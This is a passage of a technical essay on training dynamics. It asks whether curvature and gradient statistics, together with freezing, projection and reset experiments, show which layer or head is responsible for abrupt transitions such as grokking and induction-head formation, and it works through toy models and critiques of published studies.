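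The race between attention heads is still a conjecture. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* suggests that heads may be racing, because the head that learned fastest on its own also became the strongest in the full model. But starvation was incomplete in that model, since all the second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour and removing the strongest after training lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

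### Two components that fit one target

A small model shows how one component can starve another. Component A multiplies an input of 1 by three weights in a row, each equal to $a$. Component B does the same with three weights equal to $b$. The network adds the two results, and the target is 1. The remaining error and the loss are

$$r = 1 - a^3 - b^3, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}r^2.$$

The gradient for one weight in A is $-r\,a^2$, the remaining error times the product of the other two weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights follow

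$$\frac{da}{dt} = r\,a^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = r\,b^2.$$

Both equations contain the same $r$, so whatever A learns also slows B. Suppose that $a$ starts at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.1. A's weights at first grow four times as fast as B's. The final values follow from a quantity that stays constant during training. Since $1/a$ and $1/b$ both fall at rate $r$, their difference keeps its initial value:

$$\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{a} = 10 - 5 = 5.$$

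Learning stops when $r = 0$, at $a \approx 0.998$ and $b \approx 0.167$. A then supplies 99.5% of the output. B could have fitted the target alone, but the error disappeared before B had grown much. The table shows the results of several interventions. For the resets, time is counted from the reset.

| Intervention | Time until half the target is fitted | Final share of A | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
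| None | 4.1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Freeze A from the start | 9.2 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Freeze B from the start | 4.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Freeze both from the start | never | – | – |
| Reset A to 0.2 after learning | 4.1 | 88% | 12% |
| Reset A to 0.1 after learning | 5.1 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Freezing A more than doubles the training time, and B takes over. Unfreezing A afterwards would change nothing, because no error is left. The result of resetting A depends on how far back it is set. B grew from 0.1 to 0.167 during the first round, so A outgrows B again if reset to 0.2, but not if reset to 0.1.

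A curvature statistic would flag A. Once the error is zero, the largest eigenvalue of the curvature block is $3a^4$ (about 2.98) for A and $3b^4$ (about 0.0023) for B. The flag correctly identifies the component that did the learning, but we can't tell from the curvatures whether B could have replaced A.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, tested this kind of competition in linear networks with two parallel pathways. In a network with four layers per pathway, they froze one pathway for the first 150 passes through the data, and the other learned every feature. A freeze of the same length starting at pass 750 had a negligible effect. They then combined an early freeze with a permanent block that kept the other pathway from learning one feature. After the freeze, the first pathway learned only that feature. It could evidently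 still learn, but the other pathway had left it no error to reduce on the other features.

### When the race has no clear winner

The toy model's outcome depends on its depth. With one weight per component, both weights grow at the same rate $r$, so A's lead never increases. With two weights per component, the ratio of the components' outputs stays fixed. A's relative lead grows only with three or more. Kleinman and colleagues likewise found that early freezes had larger effects in deeper networks.

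The race also depends on small starting weights. When the weights start at 0.6 and 0.5 instead, A's share of the combined output rises only from 63% to 68%. Saxe and colleagues found that large initial weights removed the race in their networks as well. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analyses a network with two hidden neurons and finds that one neuron is more likely to handle the whole task when the faster neuron's weights start out more unbalanced than the slower one's.

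Large training steps can partly reverse one pathway's takeover. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that concentrating the work in one pathway gives a more sharply curved minimum than sharing it, provided that each pathway has more than two layers. In the toy model, the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is 3 if A does all the work and 2.38 if the two pathways share it equally. Plain gradient descent cannot settle where this eigenvalue exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. When Kim and Lee raised the learning rate past that limit, one pathway took over, then the weights began to oscillate and part of the work moved to the other pathway. They saw the same in a small nonlinear network.

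The optimizer is a more serious complication for transformers because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, which largely cancels the shared factor $r$. If all weights in the toy model moved at the same constant speed, A would end with 59% of the output and B with 41%. Starvation could still occur under AdamW once the useful part of the gradient is small compared with the random variation between batches, which the toy model does not include.

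Shen and colleagues consider the competition less of a problem in ordinary transformers, where all layers are of the same type and have the same potential for retrieval. These layers could still compete, however. Without a built-in advantage for any of them, which layer learns retrieval may depend on the random initialization, so the test might flag a different layer when the seed changes.

### The signature view

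Xu measures curvature with the *commutator defect*, which is how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. After intervening on gradients, he described the defect as a signature of the barrier between memorization and generalization, "rather than a directly manipulable cause". The timing in one of his modular-addition runs fits this reading. The two largest singular values of a query matrix became almost equal around step 1,700. The defect rose sharply around step 2,000, one singular value dominated by step 2,800, and generalization followed at step 3,100. The rise in curvature may therefore have been a response to a reorganization that had already begun.

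A layer-wise statistic can also flag a layer that is otherwise no different from the rest. The layers share a residual stream, so a change spread over the network can alter the curvature of every block, and one layer will always show the largest rise.

Xu's conclusion does not directly apply to a flagged layer, however. Xu computed the defect over all of the model's roughly 290,000 weights at once, so it could not show whether the change was concentrated in one layer. Also, even if raising a layer's curvature does not trigger the transition, the transition may still require that layer to learn, in which case the statistic would have identified the right layer.

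### What each view predicts

The table applies when the freezes begin before the transition and training continues after the reset. A *rival* is another part that could learn the same function.

| Intervention | Necessity view | Race view | Signature view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the flagged part | The transition fails | The transition comes later, in a rival | Same effect as freezing a matched control |
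| Freeze a matched control | No change | Little or no change | Same effect as freezing the flagged part |
| Freeze the flagged part and its rival | Fails, as with the flagged part alone | Fails, unless there is a third rival | Same effect as freezing any two similar parts |
| Freeze everything but the flagged part | Happens, if the other parts already supply what it needs | Happens in the flagged part, under the same condition | Fails or comes much later |
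| Reset the flagged part afterwards | The ability drops and returns only when that part relearns it | The ability drops, and whichever part is now ahead relearns it | Same loss as resetting a matched control |

The complement freeze cannot distinguish the necessity view from the race view, because both predict that the flagged part can learn when the rest of the model is frozen. A failed complement freeze is not decisive either, because the flagged head may depend on an earlier head that had not yet formed when the freeze began.

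On the race view, a flagged head's most likely rivals are the other heads in its layer, which are also its matched controls. Freezing one of these alone should have little effect, because the flagged head was already ahead of it. The experimenter can identify the actual rival by freezing the flagged head and seeing where the mechanism forms instead, and can then freeze both heads in a new fork.

### Where the views disagree

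Unlike the other two views, the signature view holds that the flagged part is not special. If freezing it has no more effect than freezing several matched controls, the transition does not depend on that part in particular. A larger effect would count against the signature view, but would not show whether the part was necessary or merely first.

The necessity view and the race view differ on whether another part can learn the function when the flagged part cannot. The necessity view rules this out, and the race view requires it. Seeing another part learn the function does not establish a race, because that part might have been learning it all along. The race view also requires that the flagged part was holding the other part back. If so, freezing the flagged part should leave more error for the other part to learn from, and the other part should learn faster than in the unmodified run.

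The correct view may differ between a layer and a head. In a two-layer model, the induction head has to form in the second layer because of the order of the layers, but any head in that layer might become the induction head. Freezing the whole second layer would then prevent the transition, which fits the necessity view, while freezing only its strongest head would move the mechanism to another head, which fits the race view.

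## Do curvature and gradient statistics pick the layer that matters?

Two experiments come close to testing whether curvature and gradient statistics pick the layer that matters. Xu measured curvature during grokking and then altered the gradients, but across the whole network at once. Researchers at Facebook noticed that gradient spikes in an image model began in its first layer and froze that layer. Both experiments show how hard it is to choose a fair comparison.

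### What the commutator defect responds to

Xu's commutator defect compares two very short training runs. From the current weights, take a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and call the result $\theta_{AB}$. Go back to the starting weights and use the batches in the opposite order to get $\theta_{BA}$. With step size $\eta$ and batch gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the starting point, the defect is

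$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}.$$

Without curvature, the order makes no difference and $D = 0$. For small steps,

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B),$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians on the two batches. Each measurement takes four gradient computations, and Xu uses the median of nine measurements.

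The defect is not a pure measure of curvature. The numerator contains one gradient in each term and the denominator contains two, so $D$ behaves like curvature divided by gradient size. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and the losses on the two batches are $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w+1)^2$. The curvature is $h$ everywhere, and the defect works out as

$$D = \frac{2}{|w^2 - 1|}.$$

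The defect is 0.25 at $w = 3$ and about 9.5 at $w = 1.1$. It grows 38-fold while the curvature stays the same, because one batch's gradient almost vanishes. A rising defect during training can therefore reflect sharper curvature, smaller gradients or both.

Splitting Xu's whole-network vector $\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}$ by layer would give a layer-wise statistic, but not block curvature. The entries for layer $\ell$ are approximately

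$$\eta^2 \sum_k \big(H_{B,\ell k}\, g_{A,k} - H_{A,\ell k}\, g_{B,k}\big),$$

where the sum runs over all layers $k$. The terms with $k \neq \ell$ multiply another layer's gradient by the curvature that links the two layers. A layer's share of the defect could rise because of a gradient elsewhere in the network.

### The rise before grokking

Xu trained two-layer transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, and the models generalized on four of them. He defined the onset of the defect's rise as the first measurement at which the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs on those four operations (three random seeds each), the onset came before test accuracy reached 90%, by an average of 1,117 steps.

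The lead depends strongly on the learning rate. In Xu's learning-rate sweep, it was 43% of the time to generalization at his standard rate of 0.001. At 0.00003 it was 95%, so the defect had already risen in the first 5% of that time. An experimenter could use such a warning to start saving checkpoints for later forks, but at the lower rate it would be little help in predicting when the transition will come.

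The defect grew at least 513-fold in runs that generalized and at most 47-fold on the two operations that the models never learned to generalize. This difference is clear only in hindsight, because the two groups' curves overlapped early in training. Xu also reports that the defect accelerated comparably on the four learnable operations without weight decay, although those models did not generalize. A rising defect therefore suggests that something is changing, but not what will follow or where in the network.

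### Shrinking the gradient outside a learned subspace

To move beyond timing, Xu changed the gradients themselves. He first recorded how the attention weights moved over an ordinary run and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that account for most of the movement. The resulting directions form the columns of a matrix $B$. From step 500, when the model had memorized its training pairs, he split each gradient $g$ into a part inside the space spanned by these directions and a part outside it, and shrank the outside part:

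$$g \;\to\; g_\parallel + (1-s)\,g_\perp, \qquad g_\parallel = BB^\top g, \qquad g_\perp = g - g_\parallel.$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes everything outside the subspace. At $s = 0.75$, generalization came 600 to 800 steps late for all four operations, a delay of 20 to 25%. At $s = 1$, none of the 12 runs generalized.

As a control, Xu repeated the procedure with 16 random directions in place of the 16 learned ones. At strengths below 1, the random directions shifted generalization by fewer than 50 steps. At $s = 1$ they also prevented generalization, which Xu attributes to how severely any 16 dimensions would constrain a model of 290,000 weights.

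Xu concludes from these results that grokking needs both gradient flow outside the learned subspace and access to the specific directions inside it. The procedure doesn't support the second conclusion. The learned directions keep their full gradient at every strength, so the delay cannot come from blocking them. Testing whether they are necessary would require shrinking $g_\parallel$ and leaving $g_\perp$ unchanged.

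### Why the random control changes so little

The control has a more basic problem, which comes from the combination of a huge weight space and AdamW. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 290,000-dimensional space contains on average a fraction $16/290{,}000$ of a vector's squared length. In terms of length, that is

$$\sqrt{16/290{,}000} \approx 0.74\%.$$

Almost all of the gradient therefore lies outside the random subspace, and the procedure multiplies that part by $1-s$. The altered gradient is $(1-s)\,g + s\,g_\parallel$, where the first term rescales the whole gradient and only the second depends on the chosen directions. The last column of the table gives the size of the second term relative to the first.

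| Strength $s$ | Factor on the whole gradient | Remaining effect of the random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.2% |

AdamW largely cancels such a rescaling. If every gradient shrinks by a factor $c$, the running average $m$ shrinks by $c$ and the average of squares $v$ by $c^2$, so the step stays the same:

$$\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt{c^2 v}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

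The cancellation takes time because $v$ adjusts more slowly than $m$. With Xu's settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.98$) and otherwise steady gradients, the lag at $s = 0.75$ reduces movement by about as much as 80 ordinary steps would produce. This is similar in scale to the shifts he observed, which were under 50 steps. Gradient clipping and the small constant that AdamW adds to the denominator can also keep the rescaling from cancelling completely. Apart from these effects, the random control at intermediate strengths is nearly an ordinary run.

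The same cancellation changes how to interpret the main intervention. Xu builds his basis from 16 directions, the two leading ones for each of the four attention matrices in each of the two layers. These directions are all zero for the embeddings, the MLPs and the output layer, which hold about 55% of the model's weights by a count from its stated dimensions. The gradients for those weights are multiplied by exactly $1-s$, and AdamW restores their steps to the usual size. The lasting change is therefore within the attention matrices of both layers, where the gradient along the learned directions becomes four times as strong relative to the rest at $s = 0.75$.

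The delay of 600 to 800 steps is therefore a real effect of tilting attention updates towards these directions. The random control rules out the smaller gradient scale as the cause. It cannot show that the learned directions are special, because the random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so tilting towards them changes very little. A fairer comparison would use another 16 directions from the same attention matrices that hold a similar share of the gradient, such as the main directions of movement during memorization alone.

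The learned basis also comes from a completed run. If that run includes grokking, the basis partly describes the transition it is meant to explain. An experimenter would not have it before the transition, and a model with a different initialization would probably move in different directions. Xu pools the directions from both layers, so the result does not favor either layer. Applying the projection to the attention matrices of one layer at a time would test location.

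### What happens at full strength

Weight decay could explain why all 12 runs failed at $s = 1$, so the result is not decisive. If the optimizer receives the projected gradient exactly as the formula gives it, the embeddings, MLPs and output layer get zero gradient, and weight decay shrinks them, as it does when parameters are frozen by zeroing their gradients. At Xu's learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1.0, they would fall to about 9% of their size in 2,400 steps, which is roughly the time between the start of the intervention and the point where addition normally generalizes.

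The projection also doesn't keep the weights inside the subspace. Suppose the only permitted direction for two weights is $(3, 1)$, and the projected gradient points steadily along it. AdamW divides each entry by its own typical size, so it moves the weights along $(1, 1)$, which the projection was supposed to forbid. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, a direction that is also generally outside the subspace. A full-strength run therefore combines lost gradients, distorted steps and unopposed weight decay. Its failure shows that this combination prevents learning, but not that grokking depends on curvature.

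In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly the variation in the model's last internal representation spreads over its dimensions. This evenness fell before generalization in all ten of their main runs. When they mixed representations to keep it from falling, the model generalized 5,020 steps later on average.

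Mixing might also have changed the overall size of the weights, which could itself delay grokking, so Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to track their size in an ordinary run. The delay grew to 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 runs still generalized. Weight size therefore does not explain the delay, although mixing could slow learning in ways unrelated to the evenness of the representation. The experiment also does not test whether weights need to change at the one place in the network where the statistic is measured.

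### Pushing the weights along curved directions

Xu also tried to make grokking happen earlier. Starting at step 500 of the addition task, he pushed the weights every 50 steps along the current commutator vector $\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}$. Each push was 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. In control runs, he pushed the weights equally far in random directions. All 27 runs generalized at about 3,200 steps, as usual.

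The strength of this test depends on what counts as a gradient step. If it means the learning rate times the gradient, as in the definition of the defect, the pushes were small. Clipping limits the gradient's length to 1, so 500 gradient steps have a total length of at most 0.5. A single AdamW step that moved every weight by the full learning rate would have a length of 0.54. On that reading, the largest push added at most about one ordinary step's worth of movement every 50 steps. A push along a commutator vector also does not necessarily raise the curvature where the weights land.

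Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports a different result on two other tasks. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the other task, a model tracks how deeply brackets are nested. On the bracket task, a single push along a commutator direction brought generalization forward from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a single push prevented generalization within the training time, but with repeated small noise the model generalized at about 8,500 steps.

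Neither speed-up is large compared with the differences between ordinary runs. On the bracket task, three ordinary runs with different seeds but the same learning rate took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps. For SCAN, the paper reports a 32% speed-up over the fastest baseline run, which took about 9,500 steps, but the step counts imply only 11%. A baseline average of 12,500 steps would fit the published figure. In the paper's learning-rate sweep, some ordinary SCAN runs at the same rate generalized after 6,500 to 7,200 steps, sooner than the run with added noise.

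The projection had a milder effect on these tasks too. Removing the gradient outside the learned subspace delayed generalization to about 4,500 steps for brackets and 28,500 for SCAN, but did not prevent it. The follow-up counts both delay and failure as evidence that the removed part is necessary. Strictly, only failure would support that claim, because a delay means the models could still learn the tasks without that part.

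### A gradient spike in the first layer

An earlier experiment froze a layer that gradient measurements had singled out. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) trained transformers on images without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its first layer, the patch projection, turns each patch's pixels into a vector. The training method, MoCo v3, makes two random crops of every image and trains the model to produce similar outputs for crops of the same image and dissimilar outputs for crops of different images. The researchers evaluated the model by training a linear classifier on its outputs to recognize the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

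With batches of about 4,000 images, accuracy sometimes dipped suddenly during training and then recovered. Final accuracy was 72.2%, only slightly below the 72.6% of a smoother run with batches half that size. At about 6,000 images per batch, the dips were deeper and final accuracy fell to 69.7%.

Chen and colleagues found that a gradient spike accompanied each dip. When they plotted each layer's gradient relative to its own usual size, the spike appeared first in the patch projection and up to tens of steps later in the last layers. This delay is compatible with a disturbance that starts in the first layer's weights and spreads as training continues, but also with one that affects all layers and grows at a different speed in each. The delay cannot be the time the error signal needs to cross the network, because a single backward pass computes the gradients of all layers.

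They then froze the patch projection at its random initial values throughout training. The curves became smoother, and accuracy rose by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three increasing learning rates, reaching 73.4% at the highest rate. Freezing also raised accuracy in three related training methods, by 0.8 points in SimCLR, 1.3 in BYOL and 0.6 in SwAV. Repeated runs with the same settings often differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

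The gain was greatest where training was least stable, which supports the link between the first layer and the dips. But Chen and colleagues doubt that this layer is the root cause. Training with the frozen layer became unstable again at higher learning rates, and they write that "the issue concerns all layers". They think the first layer is just easier to treat separately, because it is the only part of the main network that is not a transformer layer.

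The experiment has no matched control, and one would be hard to find. In the standard model, the patch projection maps 768 numbers (16 by 16 pixels in three colours) to a vector of 768 numbers. A random matrix of this shape almost certainly preserves all the information in the patch, so later layers can do without a trained projection. A transformer layer frozen at random values would lack whatever attention pattern it needed to learn, so freezing it could lower accuracy regardless of where the instability began.

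This also limits what we can conclude from the result about new abilities. Chen and colleagues were trying to remove a disturbance, and freezing the first layer worked because the model did not need that layer to be trained. A claim that an ability is localized in a flagged layer predicts that training the layer is necessary, so freezing it should do harm. Chen and colleagues also kept the first layer frozen throughout training. Freezing it from a checkpoint just before a spike would show more directly whether changes in that layer during the spike mattered.

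*A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) later applied MoCo v3 to ViT-Tiny, a much smaller model, and found that training the patch projection gave higher accuracy than freezing it. Instability was not the main issue in this setting. The frozen projection may have done worse partly because it lost information. ViT-Tiny usually has vectors of length 192, so a random projection discards three quarters of each patch's dimensions, while training can determine which ones are kept.

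### Separating learning from step size

A layer can also stand out because the optimizer moves it further than the others. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested whether this explains why training an existing model on a new objective often changes the vectors near the output most. Billa compared each model's internal vectors before and after training at seven depths and fitted a line to the amount of change against depth. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods.

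His control rescales the update of every layer after each optimizer step so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert} = 0.001$$

for all layers $\ell$. Each update keeps its direction, but every layer now moves by the same fraction of its size. If larger steps in the later layers had produced the whole pattern, the slope should have disappeared.

The outcome varied with the model and the objective. The table shows the slopes for next-token prediction.

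| Model | How attention and MLP are arranged | Ordinary steps | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | One after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | One after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Side by side | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Side by side | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The pattern vanished in Pythia-160m, so step size could explain it there. Step size did not explain it in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where the slope under equal steps was 0.265. For objectives that compare pairs of texts, the slope often turned negative in left-to-right models. Billa attributes this to early layers with almost no gradient, whose updates the control enlarges until they are mostly noise.

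A slope that remains when layers take equal steps is harder to interpret than one that disappears. A vector near the output contains the contributions of all the layers below it, so changes can accumulate with depth even if every layer learns the same amount. Equal steps remove another reason for later layers to stand out, but they don't prevent this accumulation. Billa's runs also concern ordinary fine-tuning and contain no abrupt transition to attribute to a layer.

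An experimenter can still use the control to test a flag by repeating the run with equal relative steps and checking whether the same layer stands out at the transition. If a different layer does, the original flag depended on how the optimizer distributed its steps. If the transition moves or disappears, the two runs no longer show the same event, so comparing them doesn't resolve the flag.

Measuring curvature relative to the size of the weights follows the same idea. When a layer moves by a small fraction $\tau$ of its size along its most sharply curved direction, the curvature contributes

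$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau^2\,\lVert W_\ell \rVert^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H_\ell)$$

to the change in loss. In the earlier two-weight network, with block curvatures $b^2$ and $a^2$, multiplying each by its own layer's squared weight gives $a^2b^2$ for both layers. This removes the false difference that came from parameter scale. It doesn't remove the effect of a change elsewhere in the network, because the relative curvature of the second layer still rises when only $a$ grows.

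### Freezing layers to save computation

Engineers use gradient statistics for the opposite purpose, to find layers that can stop learning. A frozen layer needs no gradients for its own weights, which reduces the computation needed for training. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for starting with the early layers, that they have fewer weights and learn simple features first. Early layers do have fewer weights in many image networks, but the layers of a standard transformer all have the same number.

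A widely cited rule comes from AutoFreeze, a method from 2021. As Cho, Han and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyFreeze*, describe it, AutoFreeze checks each layer at intervals and computes

$$\text{score}_K = \frac{\big|\, \lVert \Delta_{K-1} \rVert - \lVert \Delta_K \rVert \,\big|}{\lVert \Delta_{K-1} \rVert},$$

where $\Delta_K$ is the layer's total weight update since the previous check. It freezes a layer if the score is among the lowest in the network and all earlier layers are already frozen.

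A low score means that the amount of movement has stayed constant, but the layer may still be learning. APF, another method that Cho and colleagues describe, measures how much updates cancel out. For each weight, it divides the size of the average update by the average size of the updates. The invented example below applies both formulas to a single weight. The APF column gives the value after many intervals of the same kind.

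| Behaviour of the weight | Two successive updates | AutoFreeze score | APF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady movement in one direction | +10, +10 | 0 | 1 |
| Slowing movement in one direction | +10, +5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Movement back and forth | +10, −10 | 0 | near 0 |

AutoFreeze and APF both freeze when their score is low. AutoFreeze's formula gives steady progress and pointless oscillation the same score, while APF would freeze only the oscillating weight. This matters for gradual transitions, because a layer where the arithmetic circuit was forming at a constant pace during the plateau before grokking could get an AutoFreeze score of zero and become a candidate for freezing.

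These methods could in principle provide evidence about layers that are not flagged. If training reaches the same result with those layers frozen, the result does not depend on further changes in them. But AutoFreeze always starts freezing from the front, so its choices depend on depth as well as the gradient statistic. Cho and colleagues also cite work that found later layers may settle before some of the middle ones in networks with residual connections. They add that existing methods tend to freeze too much and lose accuracy.

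Their own method decides how much to freeze from the timing of the computation across several processors, then picks which weights to freeze at random. In their tests on language models with 1 to 13 billion weights, it sped up training by up to 46%, with accuracy comparable to or higher than that of the comparison methods, AutoFreeze and APF. The methods freeze different amounts at different times, so this isn't a matched control. But it does show that a freezing method can preserve final accuracy without identifying which layers have finished learning, so good accuracy after a freeze is weak evidence that the statistic chose the right layers.

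## What a failed transition shows

If freezing a flagged layer prevents a transition, the failure is compatible with four different claims, each of which needs different evidence. The failure alone doesn't show that the transition happens in that layer.

| Claim about the frozen part | Further results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Its weights had to change | The transition still occurs when the experimenter freezes matched controls instead |
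| Its weights had to change in that window | Unfreezing the part afterwards does not bring the transition back, and an equally long freeze well before the window does no harm |
| No other part could have made the change | The transition also fails with other seeds, in wider models and when the freeze starts at the first step |
| The network lost too much of its capacity to learn | Freezing matched controls also prevents the transition, but a wider model with the same part frozen goes through it |

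Freezing any layer leaves fewer trainable weights, so a network may fail to learn no matter which layer is frozen. Matched controls are the main protection against misreading such a failure. For example, Xu's full-strength projection stopped grokking with both random and learned directions, so the failure to grok is weak evidence about the learned directions.

Claims about when a layer must change require a test in which the experimenter later unfreezes it. If the transition occurs soon afterwards, the layer had to change, but it could do so later than usual.

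It is harder to show that no other part could have made the change. Another layer that could have learned the function from the start may be unable to take over by the time a freeze begins, because it has already specialized in something else. Freezing from the first step addresses this, but it holds the frozen layer at random values, which can itself disrupt training. Failed runs also can't rule out every alternative, although the architecture sometimes does, as with the order of the two heads in a two-layer induction circuit.

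### A freeze that affected one block more than another

Touchent and de la Clergerie compared two frozen blocks and two training phases, so their experiment is a useful model of a selective freeze. They measured a gain on later tasks and did not study an abrupt transition, so their results can help interpret a freeze but don't show where transitions happen.

The low layers were chosen by comparing the effect of the detour through next-token prediction in each layer against seed noise. The effect was 5 to 44 times the noise in layers 0 to 7 and about equal to it in higher layers. The middle and late layers also changed a lot, but by about as much under either objective. Without the comparison against seed noise, those layers might have stood out instead.

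The freezing experiments used a 22-layer model with about 150 million weights. The model trained on 10 billion tokens during the detour and 1 billion during the return to masked words. The scores are F1 averages over eight French biomedical tasks, with nine evaluation seeds each. The last column is calculated from the rounded averages.

| Training | Average F1 | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
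| Masked words throughout, nothing frozen | 58.9 | – |
| Detour, nothing frozen | 61.6 | 0% |
| Detour with layers 0–7 frozen | 59.3 | 85% |
| Detour with layers 8–14 frozen | 61.2 | 15% |
| Layers 0–7 frozen only during the return to masked words | 61.2 | 15% |

The difference between the two blocks is evidence against a simple loss of capacity as the explanation. Freezing seven middle layers removed nearly as many trainable weights as freezing eight low ones, but led to a drop of only 0.4 points instead of 2.3.

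Touchent and de la Clergerie say that freezing the low layers removes the benefit entirely, but their data do not support a claim that strong. The frozen model still scored 0.4 points above the masked-word baseline. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), but this does not show that the two are equal. When freezing the middle layers lowered the score by the same 0.4 points, they described the benefit as preserved. It is safer to say that most of the gain depended on the low layers. The nine seeds are evaluation seeds, so they do not measure how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

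Without a baseline that also has its low layers frozen, these experiments can't show whether the detour's benefit depends on those layers. All three freezes used the detour, and the baseline trained all its layers. Training the low layers on biomedical text might help under any objective, in which case freezing them would also lower the baseline's score. Suppose a masked-word model with layers 0 to 7 frozen scored 56.6. The detour scored 59.3 with the same layers frozen, so it would still add 2.7 points, and its benefit would not depend on the low layers.

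The comparison between phases is also uneven, because the return to masked words used a tenth as many tokens as the detour and its learning rate fell to 10% of the peak. Summed over all steps, the learning rate in this phase was only about 4% of the detour's total, so the low layers had much less opportunity to change. Freezing them during the return did little harm, which shows that the benefit survives without further changes in these layers. It is weak evidence that the detour was the only period in which they could have learned what the benefit depends on.

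No run froze layers 15 to 21. If freezing them also removed the gain, learning would have to happen both there and in the low layers. The blocks are also coarse, as Touchent and de la Clergerie acknowledge, and a single layer might account for most of the effect.

### Why the transplants don't settle the location

Touchent and de la Clergerie used DiaMED, a classification task based on clinical cases, to test their transplant of the low layers, which failed. Copying the late layers also failed, with an F1 score of 32.4% against 32.8% for the unmodified model. Copying only the attention modules across all layers raised the score to 33.9%, and copying only the MLPs raised it to 35.3%, about a third of the way from the unmodified model's score to the detour model's 39.9%.

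These scores come from a simple classifier trained on the model's fixed outputs, with three seeds, whereas the freezing experiments fine-tuned the whole model. On the same task, the detour added 7.1 points with the classifier and 4.0 points with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might therefore have recovered some of the information that the transplants failed to carry over.

A control could copy the low layers between two masked-word models with different seeds to measure the harm from mismatched neighbouring layers alone. If that also lowered the score, the mismatch could be hiding a benefit that the low layers carry. Without this control, the failed transplant doesn't contradict the freezing result.

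### Training only three directions of an induction circuit

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a complement freeze, which tests whether learning in the chosen part is enough. The model receives a series of items, each followed by its label, then one of those items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers and an output layer, but no MLPs. Each attention layer appends its result to the existing vector, whereas an ordinary transformer would add it.

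With vectors of length 32 for each item and label, the model has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that under idealized training these weights can only move along 19 directions. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, and that rotating the items or labels leaves the distribution unchanged. It shows that if the weights have a certain repeating pattern, the gradient has the same pattern, so every step preserves it.

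Only three of the 19 directions grew large in their experiments, one in each of the three weight matrices:

- $\alpha$, in the first attention layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second attention layer, makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, copies the label to the output.

When only these three directions could change and the other 16 were held at zero, the induction circuit's emergence was "unaffected, even slightly accelerated". The circuit therefore does not need the other 16 directions to form.

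This does not show which layer the transition happens in, because the three directions span all three weight matrices. Muşat and colleagues also chose the directions after seeing which ones grew in a completed run. Since all weights start at zero, the frozen directions stay at zero and add nothing to the computation. In an ordinary transformer, however, a complement freeze leaves the rest of the network at random or partly trained values, which can interfere with the part that is still learning.

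### Freezing each of the three directions

The same model can show how different readings of a failure come apart. Muşat and colleagues derive its loss when only the three directions can change, the inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the question always concerns the last of $N$ pairs:

$$L = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + \frac{\gamma^2\,(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right)$$

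Here $s$ is the attention on the correct label relative to any other token. It starts at 1, when attention is uniform. Following the gradient of this loss in very small steps, with 16 pairs and all three values starting at zero, gives these approximate times:

| Intervention | Effect on the other directions | Time until the loss falls from 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 630 |
| Hold $\alpha$ at 0 | $\beta$ grows to about 53 instead of 3 | 9,100 |
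| Hold $\beta$ at 0 | Only $\gamma$ learns, and the loss stays above 0.96 | never |
| Hold $\gamma$ at 0 | Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ receives a gradient | never |
| Hold $\gamma$ at 1 once it gets there | Both learn almost as usual | 660 |

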